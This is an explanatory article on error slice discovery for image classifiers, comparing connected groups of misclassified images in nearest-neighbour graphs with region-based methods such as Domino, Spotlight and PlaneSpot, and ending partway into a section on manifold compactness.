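# Error slice discovery for image classifiers: connected groups of failures in nearest-neighbour graphs

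## Classifier errors, image features and neighbour graphs

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Error slice discovery is the search for kinds of picture that a classifier often gets wrong, even if it is accurate overall. A standard example comes from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as hair colour and sex. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to tell whether the person in a photograph has blond hair. The network correctly classified 98.2% of the photographs of people who are not blond and 76.4% of those of people who are. The researchers then searched the photographs of blond people and found a group on which the network's accuracy was only 33.8%. The faces they drew at random from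 this group were all men's. The probable reason is that the network relied on a spurious correlation between blond hair and sex, since most of the blond people in the training photographs are women.

Error slice discovery examines where a trained classifier fails, without changing the classifier. An image is misclassified when the predicted class differs from the true label. Researchers usually search validation images, which were not used in training, because a modern network fits its training images almost perfectly and makes too few mistakes on them to study.

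Average accuracy barely reflects the classifier's errors on blond men. The classifier reached 95.3% accuracy over all the CelebA photographs but only 37.8% on the worst of the groups that CelebA's labels define. This gap is possible because a group that makes up 1% of the images can lower the average by at most one percentage point, even if the classifier gets every member wrong. The average also barely changes when the worst group improves. When Yu and colleagues added training photographs of the kinds that their search had singled out, accuracy on the worst group rose to 59.8%, while the average rose to 95.4%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen photographs raised accuracy on the worst group only to 42.4%.

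In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues looked through the mistakes that ResNet-18, a widely used network, made when telling cars from everything else. There were only 155 mistakes on 50,000 images, but they still found it slow and difficult to pick out trends by eye, and several of the mistakes seemed to be mislabelled cars. Their software, Domino, then found a group of photographs taken from inside cars, most of which the network had failed to recognise. Such a group is called an error slice, which is a subset of the data on which a classifier does worse than average and whose members share something recognisable. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a fixed classifier and a dataset and returns candidate error slices.

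### Two requirements for an error slice

Most of the field accepts both parts of that definition. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) require that the classifier underperform on the slice and that the slice be coherent, meaning that its members fit a concept people can understand. The wording has barely changed since. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a paper on medical images, defines an error slice as a coherent subset on which the model consistently underperforms. The members may share, for example, the view from which a scan was taken or the patient's demographics.

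Anyone who has the true labels can calculate underperformance from the average loss on the slice, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. In the simplest case an error scores 1 and a correct answer 0, so the average loss is the error rate. Yu and colleagues require the slice's average to exceed the average over all the data by some margin, and *GH-ESD* (2025) presents this formula as the traditional one. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead compare the slice with the rest of the data, and set the margin at ten percentage points of accuracy. The choice of comparison makes little difference for small slices, because if a slice holds a fraction p of the data, its gap to the whole is (1 − p) times its gap to the rest.

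Keeping the comparison within one class matters more. In the CelebA example, the error rate is 23.6% for blond people and less than 5% overall. A random handful of blond people would therefore, on average, pass a threshold set ten or even fifteen points above the overall rate, even though they share only their hair colour. The 2026 medical framework avoids this by comparing images of the same class with and without a given attribute, and Yu and colleagues run their search on each class separately.

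Coherence is harder to define. Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, call this requirement "subjective and implicit". They imagine two medical experts who interpret the same group of misclassified brain scans in different but reasonable ways. Existing labels help only when they cover the trait that the images share. Among the people who are not blond, Yu and colleagues found a slice of women photographed in a vintage, 20th-century style. CelebA has no label for that style, so someone had to notice it by looking at the pictures. Some groups fail the requirement outright, such as a slice that Domino returned for the car detector, whose images had nothing evident in common.

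### Features and the distance between images

To compare pictures by computer, one first has to turn them into numbers that reflect their content. Raw pixel values do this badly, since a small shift of the camera changes nearly all of them. Researchers therefore use features, also called an embedding: the vector, or list of numbers, by which a neural network represents an image. A vector of 512 numbers is typical, and it makes each image a point in a space of 512 dimensions. The usual measure of how far apart two images x and y lie is the Euclidean distance,

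√((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₅₁₂ − y₅₁₂)²),

which is ordinary straight-line distance with more coordinates. Two images are similar, for the purposes of an algorithm, when this number is small.

The features can come from the classifier itself or from a separate model with broader training. The classifier's activations (the outputs of its last layer before the decision) are already available, but they reflect the distinctions that were useful in its training. A hair-colour classifier does not need to distinguish a beach from an office, so it may place two photographs close together that a person would never group. For the separate model, most researchers use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and text so that a picture and a fitting description lie close together in one space. CLIP features are closer to the distinctions people recognise, but they also separate images by traits that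 may not have influenced the classifier's mistakes.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the choice by holding their search algorithm constant and changing only the features. They planted slices in natural-image data and measured precision-at-10, the share of the ten top-ranked images in a discovered slice that really belong to the planted one. CLIP features beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller where the classifier had come to rely on a correlated attribute, as with blond hair and women. Their explanation is that a classifier which depends on an attribute will probably carry information about it in its activations. In the same test BiT, a model with no training on text, did as well as CLIP. So for real trained classifiers the gain seems to come from using a separate, broadly trained model, and the text adds little. (CLIP did lead BiT by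 nine points when the researchers simulated the classifier's predictions.)

The choice of features affects any comparison between methods. Nguyen and Nguyen measure distances between classifier activations, while Yu and colleagues use CLIP for images. If their methods return different groups from the same data, the difference may come from the features as much as from how each method defines a group.

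### Neighbour graphs and connected components

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges that join some pairs of them. In a k-nearest-neighbour graph of images, each image is a node and is joined by edges to the k other images closest to it. The number k is called the neighbourhood size, and Yu and colleagues set it to 10.

"Accordingly" leaves a choice open, because nearness in this sense can run one way only. Suppose three images A, B and C lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3, and k is 1. A and B are each other's nearest neighbour. C's nearest neighbour is B, but B's is A. Does an edge join B and C? Maier, Hein and von Luxburg (2009), in *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters*, distinguish two answers:

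- The symmetric graph joins two points if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours. It has the edges A–B and B–C.
- The mutual graph joins two points only if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours. It has the edge A–B and leaves C alone.

Names for these graphs vary, as Maier and colleagues warn, and the symmetric graph often has no special name. Yu and colleagues instead use a directed graph, with an edge from one image to another whenever the second is among the first one's k nearest neighbours.

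Every node has at least k edges in the symmetric graph and at most k in the mutual graph, where an outlying image may have none. According to *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), the mutual graph tends to connect points within regions of constant point density but not to connect regions of different density to each other. The tutorial describes it as well suited to finding clusters of different densities, but generally recommends trying the ordinary k-nearest-neighbour graph first.

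A path is a sequence of edges leading from one node to another. A connected component is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another by paths, with no path to any node outside the set. In the example, the symmetric graph has a single component, {A, B, C}, and the mutual graph has two, {A, B} and {C}. Every node belongs to exactly one component. A simple search finds the components by starting at any node and following edges until there are no new nodes to reach. The nodes reached form one component, and the search repeats from an unvisited node until every node has been visited.

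Two images belong to the same component if a path of edges connects them. Images at opposite ends of a long chain therefore share a component even if they look nothing alike, as long as each image is close enough to the next to be linked by an edge. In the simplest kind of graph clustering, each component is a cluster. Nguyen and Nguyen apply this idea to the misclassified images alone and call a large enough connected group a failure pattern.

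### The benchmark dcbench

Much of the evidence about slice discovery rests on *dcbench* (Eyuboglu, Karlas and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark presented at a workshop on data management. Its slice-discovery part has a known right answer, which real data lacks. The builders choose a slice in advance, manipulate a dataset so that a classifier will probably do badly on that slice, train the classifier, and then check whether a method can find the slice without being told.

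Yu and colleagues count 886 public settings, each with a trained ResNet-18, a validation set and a test set. The settings contain three kinds of slices. In 520 of them, the slices are correlation slices, made by selecting CelebA photographs so that two attributes occur together more often than they otherwise would. In one example by Eyuboglu and colleagues, neckties and eyeglasses have a correlation of 0.8. A necktie detector trained on those photographs correctly classified 99.1% of the people without neckties, but only 51.9% of the people without neckties who wore glasses.

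The other settings use ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images whose 1,000 classes form a hierarchy. Of these settings, 118 have rare slices, in which a subclass makes up 1% to 10% of its class in the training data. In the example from dcbench's documentation, hay makes up 1.7% of the food class. The remaining 248 have noisy-label slices, in which the builders mislabelled 1% to 30% of a subclass. Errors in real labels are also uneven, for instance when annotators disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich.

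The *Domino* paper reports 1,235 settings with trained models, but a listing in the dcbench documentation shows 1,023. In the paper's total, 984 settings use natural images and the rest use chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. According to the documentation's *Tasks* page, each problem includes both the classifier's activations and CLIP features, so researchers can run a method on either.

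Scores on dcbench need some care because a trained classifier may have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one gets no credit for it. To address this, Eyuboglu and colleagues added simulated classifiers whose other errors fall at random. Planting a weakness also does not always work. Yu and colleagues found that the classifier did better on a number of the supposed error slices than it did overall, and they kept only the worst slice in each setting. They also object that slices built from existing labels cannot represent failures that no label describes, like the vintage photographs. In addition, nearly 60% of the public settings come from a single collection of faces. Nguyen and Nguyen adapted 15 of the datasets but computed their own ground truth from the neighbour graph, so their detection rates do not measure how well connected groups match the planted slices.

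Outside benchmarks with planted slices, researchers need another criterion for treating a set of errors as one slice. Nguyen and Nguyen group errors that are connected by paths in a neighbour graph. Yu and colleagues look for a compact region of the feature space with a raised error rate, as Domino did before them. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups errors that share a cause, such as misjudging the concept "dark skin" in a picture of a skin lesion. Some other methods start from concepts that already have names and measure how well the classifier does on the images that fit them.

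## Failure patterns as connected groups of misclassified images

Nguyen and Nguyen presented their definition of a failure pattern at the 2023 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. A single misclassified image may be an accident, but they take many errors close together in the feature space as a sign of a systematic fault, such as a detector that misses objects in low light. Their definition turns "many" and "close together" into conditions that a computer can check.

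### From activations to groups

The experiments use 15 classifiers and datasets from dcbench, with about 6,000 images in each dataset. Every image comes with 512 activations, a true label and a predicted label. Nguyen and Nguyen construct the groups in five steps:

1. Rescale the features. For each of the 512 activations, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Otherwise the activations with the widest range would dominate the Euclidean distance.
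2. Build the mutual k-nearest-neighbour graph on all the images, whether the classifier got them right or wrong.
3. Delete every correctly classified image, along with its edges. What remains is the error graph.
4. Find the connected components of the error graph by depth-first search, which follows each path of edges to its end before backing up to try another.
5. Keep the components that have at least M members. These are the failure patterns. Each member receives the number of its pattern, and all other images receive −1.

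(In describing the experiments the researchers write "greater than M", which would exclude groups of exactly M. The definition itself has "at least M".)

Building the graph before deleting the correctly classified images helps avoid linking errors that are far apart. If an error's k nearest neighbours are all correctly classified, it loses its edges in step 3 and becomes isolated. If the graph contained only errors, two distant errors could be connected because neither had a closer one. Step 3 is also the only step that needs true labels.

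The search takes little compute because depth-first search runs in time proportional to the size of the graph, and a mutual graph of 6,088 images with k = 7 has at most 21,308 edges.

### Definition 3.1

These steps are one version of Nguyen and Nguyen's broader Definition 3.1. It defines a failure pattern as a subgraph of the error graph that satisfies a connectivity criterion C and has at least M nodes. The user chooses C, M and the rule for drawing edges.

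Edges connect images that the user regards as similar. A user who trusts the activations to capture similarity can connect mutual nearest neighbours in the activation space. Another might measure distances between CLIP features, or connect only images with the same predicted class. The researchers see this freedom as an advantage, because what people regard as a failure depends on their field and purpose.

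The strictest criterion they mention is completeness, which requires an edge between every two members. This is very hard to satisfy in a mutual graph, because each image has at most k edges and a complete group therefore has at most k + 1 members. Four of the 15 datasets have k = 7 and M = 10, so they cannot contain a complete failure pattern. The weakest criterion is plain connectedness, which requires only a path between every two members. The researchers also name "super-κ connectivity" without explaining it. In graph theory, κ is the smallest number of nodes whose removal disconnects a graph, and a graph is super-κ if every such smallest removal isolates a single node. A long chain fails this test because removing a node near the middle leaves two pieces with more than one node each.

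For their experiments they choose maximally connected subgraphs, also called connected components. Without the word "maximally", any connected part of a pattern would also be a pattern if it had at least M members, and a single-file chain of 50 errors would contain 861 overlapping patterns of ten or more errors.

The threshold M is how much evidence the user requires. At M = 1, every single error counts as a pattern. The experiments use M = 10 throughout, partly to give a person enough images to recognise what they have in common. Whether ten linked errors could arise by chance is a separate question.

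### A worked example

Suppose nine images, a to i, have only one feature each, so they lie on a line. Let k be 2 and M be 3. The classifier gets d, g and i right and the other six wrong.

| Image | Position | Two nearest neighbours | Mutual edges to | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | b, c | b | wrong |
| b | 1 | a, c | a, c | wrong |
| c | 2.1 | b, d | b, d | wrong |
| d | 3.3 | c, e | c, e | right |
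| e | 4.6 | d, f | d, f | wrong |
| f | 6 | e, d | e | wrong |
| g | 10 | h, i | h, i | right |
| h | 11 | g, i | g, i | wrong |
| i | 12.1 | h, g | h, g | right |

Image c is one of a's two nearest neighbours, but a is not one of c's, so no edge joins them. The same is true of f and d. The full graph therefore consists of a chain, a–b–c–d–e–f, and a triangle of g, h and i.

Deleting d breaks the chain, and deleting g and i leaves h without edges. The error graph has three edges left: a–b, b–c and e–f. Its components are {a, b, c}, {e, f} and {h}. Only {a, b, c} has three members, so there is one failure pattern. Under completeness there would be no failure pattern, since a and c share no edge.

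Nguyen and Nguyen treat errors inside failure patterns as signal and all other errors as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the number of misclassified images inside failure patterns divided by the number outside them. Here the pattern contains three errors and three others (e, f and h) lie outside it, so the SNR is 3/3 = 1.

An SNR of s means that a share s/(1 + s) of the errors belongs to patterns. Across the 15 datasets, the SNR ranges from 0.15 to 3.78, so patterns contain between about 13% and 79% of the errors. The researchers expect patterns to be easier to find in datasets with a high SNR. "Noise" is a slightly misleading name for the other errors. Images e and f are connected by an edge and count as noise only because their group is too small. With M = 2, they would form a second pattern, and the SNR of the same nine images would be 5.

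### The case for the definition

Nguyen and Nguyen justify grouping errors in this way by assuming, as several earlier methods do, that a classifier's activations contain the essential information about what it used to decide. Two images with similar activations should then be alike in ways that affect its decisions. This is the weakest part of the argument, since Eyuboglu and colleagues recovered planted slices better from CLIP features than from activations. But the edge rule works with any features, so a user can switch to CLIP without changing the rest of the construction.

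Requiring edges to be mutual helps prevent unusual images from being linked to dissimilar ones. An unusual image always has some nearest neighbours, however distant, but those neighbours usually have closer images of their own, so the link is not mutual. The researchers also cite a 1997 theorem by Brito and colleagues that the components of a mutual graph recover the clusters in a sample if k is suitable. However, the theorem applies to the graph of a whole sample, and an error graph is what remains of such a graph after a deletion that depends on the classifier.

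Using connected components also means that the number of groups doesn't have to be chosen in advance. In dcbench, the settings for finding hay among pictures of food specify five predicted slices. Nguyen and Nguyen plot the patterns in four of their datasets and find four, eight, six and four. The groups can also have any shape. For example, if a classifier fails on photographs that range from slightly tilted to almost sideways, these may form a long curved band in the feature space. A method that looks for round clusters would split the band or miss it, but a single connected component can contain all of it.

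Many errors probably belong to no group, for instance because the image is blurred or mislabelled. The connected-group definition excludes these errors, whereas a method that assigns every error to a group would mix them with the systematic failures.

The definition's most distinctive advantage is that a computer can confirm a failure pattern before all the images are labelled. If a slice must make sense to people, someone has to look at it and decide. Here, a computer can check after each batch of labels whether the errors found so far include a connected group of M. Later labels cannot overturn a positive answer, because the edges depend only on the features and new errors never shrink or split a group. In the example, a user who has labelled only a, b and c already knows that they belong to a failure pattern, whatever the other six labels turn out to be. By contrast, a slice identified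 by its error rate may no longer qualify if later correct predictions lower that rate. The definition therefore suits a search that tries to find failures with few labels, which is what the researchers developed it for.

### Four groups of photographs

Do the groups mean anything to a person? The direct evidence is a set of pictures from one dataset, which Nguyen and Nguyen call id_1. It is a set of CelebA faces, and according to dcbench the classifier's task is to detect necklaces. The classifier misclassified 572 of the 6,088 images. With k = 7 and M = 10, the researchers found four failure patterns and described them as follows:

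- blonde women with tanned skin
- women wearing earrings
- photographs taken at a tilted angle
- photographs with dark backgrounds.

These are plausible weaknesses for a necklace detector, since earrings often go with necklaces and a dark background changes the contrast around the neck. A slice discovery method should produce descriptions like these, and CelebA has no label for two of the traits, the tilt and the background. But the dataset's SNR is 0.15, so only about 75 of the 572 errors belong to a pattern, or roughly 19 per group.

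The pictures are weak evidence, because the people who chose the definition also looked at the groups and named them. Someone who knows that 19 photographs belong together will look for a shared trait and may well find one. The trait is informative only if it is rarer among the other errors, and many women in CelebA wear earrings. CelebA has labels for earrings and blond hair, so the researchers could easily have compared each group with the remaining errors, but they report no such comparison. They also did not run a study with independent viewers. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled user study of slice discovery, but it tested two other algorithms.

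The dataset id_5 would have allowed a better test. In this dataset the classifier recognises food, and dcbench lists menus as the slice on which its builders expected poor results. Nguyen and Nguyen found eight patterns there, which hold about 326 of the 1,019 errors. A pattern made up mostly of menus would be good evidence for the definition. The dcbench files include the true slice labels needed to check this, but Nguyen and Nguyen show the eight patterns only as coloured dots on a plot.

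### Correct images among the errors

A failure pattern contains only misclassified images, so the classifier's accuracy on it is 0% by definition. Every pattern therefore meets the usual requirement that a slice have below-average accuracy, even if the classifier does well on similar images around it.

How much this matters depends on k. In id_1, every member of a pattern has at least one other error among its seven nearest neighbours. The error rate around it is therefore at least 14%, which is worse than the 9.4% in the whole dataset. In id_15, Nguyen and Nguyen set k to 24, and the classifier gets 26% of the images wrong. A member of a pattern there needs only one error among its 24 neighbours, or 4%. If such a dataset contained 100 tilted photographs, all close together, and the classifier got ten of them wrong, the ten errors could be near enough to one another to form a pattern. A user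 who looked at them would conclude that the classifier has trouble with tilted photographs, even though its error rate on them is 10%, less than half its overall rate.

The correct images have some influence, because they take up places among an error's nearest neighbours and because removing them can break a group apart. The second effect is rather severe in the nine-image example. The classifier fails on five of the six images from a to f, an error rate of 83%, but it classifies d correctly, so the pattern shrinks to three members and e and f become noise. Such breaks should be less common in a 512-dimensional space, since there are usually other paths around a single correct image.

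The simplest remedy is to go back to the full graph once the patterns are known and count the correctly classified images near each one. The researchers do not report these counts, which would also help with new images. An unlabelled photograph cannot belong to a failure pattern until someone has established that the classifier got it wrong, so a user can only say that it lies close to one. To judge how worrying that is, the user needs the error rate among nearby images.

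### Long chains

Suppose the classifier had also got d wrong. The six images from a to f would then form a single failure pattern, and the SNR would rise from 1 to 6. Images a and f would belong to the same pattern even though they are 6 apart. Images f and g are only 4 apart, but even the full graph has no path between them.

Connected components tend to join distant images through a series of short steps, which is called chaining. Single-linkage clustering, a much older method that merges two groups whenever their closest members are near enough, is known for the same behaviour.

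Chaining helps with the tilted photographs because the two ends of the band still share the tilt. It does harm when the shared trait changes along the chain. In id_1, a few tanned blonde women with earrings could connect the tanned blonde women to the women with earrings, and some earring wearers in front of dark backgrounds could bring in a third group. The result would be one large pattern too varied to describe in a phrase. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that separate patterns merge as k grows. A stricter criterion C would prevent some of these mergers, but they did not test one.

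### Other uses of connectivity

Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018) had already grouped errors by connectivity in *Fibres of Failure*. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images in which they had flipped 25% of the pixels at random. Its accuracy fell from 99.05% to 40.45%. To sort the failures, they used Mapper, an algorithm that summarises a dataset as a graph. Mapper first divided the images into overlapping bins based on the true digit, the probabilities that the network gave to the true digit and to its own answer, and a one-number summary of the activations. Within each bin, single-linkage clustering grouped images with similar activations. Each cluster became a node, and an edge joined two nodes if their clusters shared an image. Finally, they divided this graph into tightly connected groups with similar prediction error and kept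 the groups with at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05%, about 40 in total.

Unlike a failure pattern under Definition 3.1, such a group may contain correctly classified images, and all its members show the same digit. The groups are also smaller than connected components. *Fibers of Failure* (Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues, 2020) gives a longer account, in which the part of the graph for the digit 5 has two components, which the software divided into four groups. Three of the four were failures. The network tended to classify the digit as an 8 in all three, apparently in part because the noise had closed the loop of the 5, but in two of them it also leaned towards 2 and 3, a difference that the components alone would not have shown.

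Carlsson and colleagues also tested whether their groups were useful. They trained simple classifiers to recognise images that resembled each group, and replaced the network's answer on those images with the group's true digit. On 10,000 new noisy images, accuracy rose from 41.14% to 60.47%. This is better evidence than inspecting the images, because an arbitrary collection of errors would hardly help with new ones. However, some of the gain may come simply from training the added classifiers on noisy digits, which the network had never seen. The researchers did not compare them with a classifier trained on the same digits without any groups. When they applied the method to a model that predicts the electricity use of a steel furnace, they found 88 groups covering 82% of the data, but the corrections made almost no practical difference.

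In *Topological structure of complex predictions*, Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022) build a nearest-neighbour graph from a network's features, split the images by their predictions, and treat the connected components of each piece as clusters. In the resulting map of a ten-class set of photographs, they found a group of cars labelled "cassette player", perhaps because sellers had mentioned the cassette player in their advertisements. A classifier that correctly recognised those cars would produce a connected group of errors caused by the wrong labels. A more direct use of Mapper gave too many tiny components to learn from, so they merged small components with their neighbours. Under Definition 3.1, the errors in such small components would count as noise.

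Software testing researchers regularly use a closely related definition. Density-based clustering links points through chains of near neighbours in sufficiently crowded regions and leaves out isolated points. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) applies it to images on which automotive networks fail, using features from a network trained on ImageNet, to find "arbitrary shaped clusters" that suggest causes of error. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) compares 99 ways of grouping failures. The best used the density-based algorithm DBSCAN, and its clusters consisted almost exclusively of images from one failure scenario. This is the strongest outside support for grouping errors by connectivity, but it applies to a different algorithm and depends heavily on the features. Among the combinations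 that used HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN, average scores over six tests ranged from 0% to 78.8%. *CAFD* (2026) uses density-based clusters of failing inputs to estimate how many distinct faults a network has. It counts a fault as detected if a set of test images includes at least one image from the corresponding cluster.

These testing methods cluster only the failures, so correctly classified images influence the groups even less than they do in a mutual graph of the whole dataset. The testing researchers have been more careful about the type of error. The edge rule that Nguyen and Nguyen use allows a necklace detector's missed necklaces and false detections in the same pattern. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) adds the true class and the predicted class to the 512 features of each failing image before clustering, on the reasoning that errors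 with a common cause tend to involve the same confusion.

Nguyen and Nguyen could adopt the same change without giving up anything else. They "do not aim to provide a normative answer" to what a failure is, and they let the user supply the definition. Their search needs only a rule that a computer can check after each batch of labels, so a user who objects to mixed classes can forbid edges between classes, and one who objects to long chains can choose a stricter C.

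## Error slices as compact regions with a raised error rate

A failure pattern under Definition 3.1 contains only errors, however the user sets the edges and the connectivity criterion. Most researchers who study error slices also include correctly classified images. They define a slice as all the images in a region of the feature space, and call it an error slice if its average loss is well above the average elsewhere.

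One reason is that errors seen on their own can make a classifier look much worse than it is, as in the earlier example of the ten misclassified tilted photographs. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the same warning about methods that return only errors.

### The condition on average loss

Written in terms of loss, the condition that Eyuboglu and colleagues use is

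E[ℓ | inside the slice] > E[ℓ | outside the slice] + ε.

Here ℓ is the loss on an image, E is the average over all images the classifier might receive, and ε is a margin that the user chooses. Yu and colleagues put E[ℓ] + ε on the right-hand side instead. Both versions average over a whole distribution of images, so a slice needs a rule for deciding whether any given image belongs to it. Eyuboglu and colleagues call this rule a slicing function.

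With such a rule, researchers can measure the error rate on images that played no part in the search; a failure pattern allows no comparable check. A search for high loss will partly pick out regions where the classifier was merely unlucky, so the error rate on the searched images will be too high. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore fit their slicing functions on validation images and score them on separate test images. Yu and colleagues do the same, and their figure of 33.8% accuracy on a slice of blond people comes from the test set. If the slice had been a fluke, its test accuracy would have been closer to the 76.4% for blond people in general.

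If the rule uses only the features, it can also flag a new photograph before anyone knows its true label. Only some of the methods below meet this condition, because a slicing function as defined by Eyuboglu and colleagues may take the true label as an input.

Regions may also overlap. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* lets one image belong to several slices, so a tilted photograph with a dark background could count towards both weaknesses. In an error graph, the same photograph belongs to exactly one component.

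The user has to decide how large a region should be. Without a minimum size, the region with the highest average loss is just the single image with the highest loss.

### Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot

Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, introduced, is the simplest of the region methods. It places a movable centre μ in the space of the classifier's own activations and gives each image xᵢ the weight

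kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0).

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/√τ. The algorithm looks for the μ and τ that maximise the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, while keeping the total weight Σkᵢ above a chosen minimum. It starts with a spotlight wide enough to cover the whole dataset and narrows it over 5,000 small steps. To find a second spotlight, it lowers the loss of each image in proportion to its weight in the first one and searches again.

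In *The Spotlight*'s experiments, d'Eon and colleagues chose the minimum spotlight size by eye, and they doubt that anyone could set it automatically. Spotlights of about 0.1% of the data were too selective to show a common trait, and those of about 10% included too many low-loss images. The researchers settled on 2% for images. On a classifier that guesses gender from faces, the first three spotlights showed side views and badly framed shots; Asian children; and obscured or shadowed faces. The images with the highest individual losses had no such traits in common.

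The Spotlight paper also tests whether the method can recover a known group of images. In a set of 3,000 ImageNet pictures from ten broad classes, all 50 pictures of one subclass were given random labels, and Spotlight had to find those 50. Over 600 runs, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was typically around 0.7. Ordinary clustering sometimes did as well but often did much worse, because its clusters varied greatly in size.

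Domino covers the whole dataset with regions instead of searching for one at a time. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that each image comes from one of several hidden slices. Every slice j has its own bell-shaped cloud of CLIP features z, its own mix of true labels y and its own mix of predictions ŷ. The algorithm adjusts the slices to make the validation data as probable as possible, by maximising

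Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

The exponent γ sets the balance between appearance and error. At γ = 0, Domino ignores labels and predictions and clusters images by appearance alone. A large γ produces slices that consist mostly of one kind of outcome, such as neckties the classifier missed. Domino then assigns a phrase to each slice by comparing the slice's average CLIP features with those of thousands of candidate phrases.

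In its own evaluation, Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On rare and noisy-label slices in natural images, its precision-at-10 was about twice that of the next best algorithm when both used CLIP features. On correlation slices, however, a baseline that sorted images by true and predicted class, without clustering, outperformed Domino. When a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, the type of mistake may already identify most of the slice, with similarity between images adding little.

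Domino's lead over Spotlight is in dispute. d'Eon and colleagues write that the comparison by Eyuboglu and colleagues does not match their experience, and they suspect that a low learning rate worsened Spotlight's results. Eyuboglu and colleagues used the Spotlight software's default settings, but these allowed only 1,000 steps per spotlight.

PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, clusters images in few dimensions because clustering is usually easier there. It takes the images of one class, compresses the classifier's activations to a two-dimensional map, and adds a third coordinate, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a small weight w. A standard mixture model then finds clusters among these points, and PlaneSpot ranks them by error rate times number of errors. On the 20 synthetic datasets used for tuning, raising w from 0, where confidence has no effect,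 to 0.025 increased the share of planted weaknesses found from 57% to 95%. In another set of trials, the share was 85% with a two-dimensional map and 53% with a sixteen-dimensional one.

### Planted blindspots in SpotCheck

To compare the methods, Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, which generates simple synthetic images. Each image shows shapes or text that vary in size, colour and texture, and the classifier has to tell whether a square is present. A blindspot is a combination of five to seven traits, such as a striped square with orange text on a speckled background. The researchers gave every training image in a blindspot the wrong label, so the classifier learned to misclassify those images. Because they had defined all the traits, they could check that the classifier had no other weaknesses, which is impossible with photographs.

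They made 100 such datasets, each with one to three blindspots, and allowed each method to return up to ten slices. A slice belongs to a blindspot if at least 80% of the slice's images are in it. A blindspot counts as found if the slices that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. The discovery rate is the share of blindspots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned slices that belong to no blindspot. Besides the three methods above, they tested Barlow, which divides the feature space with a decision tree.

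| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from photographs in the COCO collection, with blindspots such as zebras or elephants with people. Of 90 classifiers trained on these photographs, 65 had learned all the intended blindspots. The discovery rates are far lower than on synthetic images, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. Domino also overtakes Spotlight on photographs. Further tests suggest that this is partly because Domino's CLIP features suit photographs better than coloured shapes. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on photographs is only about twice the standard error of either figure, and Domino found the blindspot more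 often when a classifier had a single, broadly defined one.

All four methods did worse when a classifier had more blindspots. All except Spotlight also did worse when a blindspot had a more specific definition, which makes it rarer. Every method struggled with blindspots that depended on whether the square was above the middle of the image. Spotlight's results also varied with its minimum size setting. In the tuning trials, its discovery rates were 49%, 88%, 88% and 48% with minimum sizes of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4% of the data. The two middle values tied on average, but one worked better for specific definitions and the other for broad ones. Users with real data can't tune the setting this way because they have no list of true blindspots.

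The methods missed many blindspots because they merged them with others. Of the images in blindspots that PlaneSpot missed, 57% were in slices that combined two or more blindspots, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. In eight of the ten datasets where PlaneSpot merged the most, Plumb and colleagues could easily see the blindspots as separate groups on the two-dimensional map, so the merging happened in the clustering rather than in the features. On maps of real datasets, they also found that many known weaknesses formed small or oddly shaped groups, which a standard clustering algorithm would probably not return. Both findings favour connected components, which separate wherever there is a gap and can take any shape, but the comparison didn't include a method of that kind.

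A large limitation of SpotCheck for this question is that its classifiers get nearly every image in a blindspot wrong and nearly every other image right. A region with a raised error rate and a group of neighbouring errors are then almost the same set, so the experiments cannot show which definition works better for a weakness where the classifier fails, say, 40% of the time. Plumb and colleagues tried milder ways of planting blindspots, but with 30% of the labels wrong, the classifiers learned the intended blindspots in only 5 of 50 datasets.

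### Manifold compactness

By 2025, researchers were complaining that slices from clustering often made little sense to people. *FailureAtlas* (2025) attributes this to "entangled representations", in which one region of the feature space mixes several traits. Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the algorithms. Domino and PlaneSpot favour coherent slices only indirectly, through the shapes of their clusters, because neither maximises an explicit measure of coherence.

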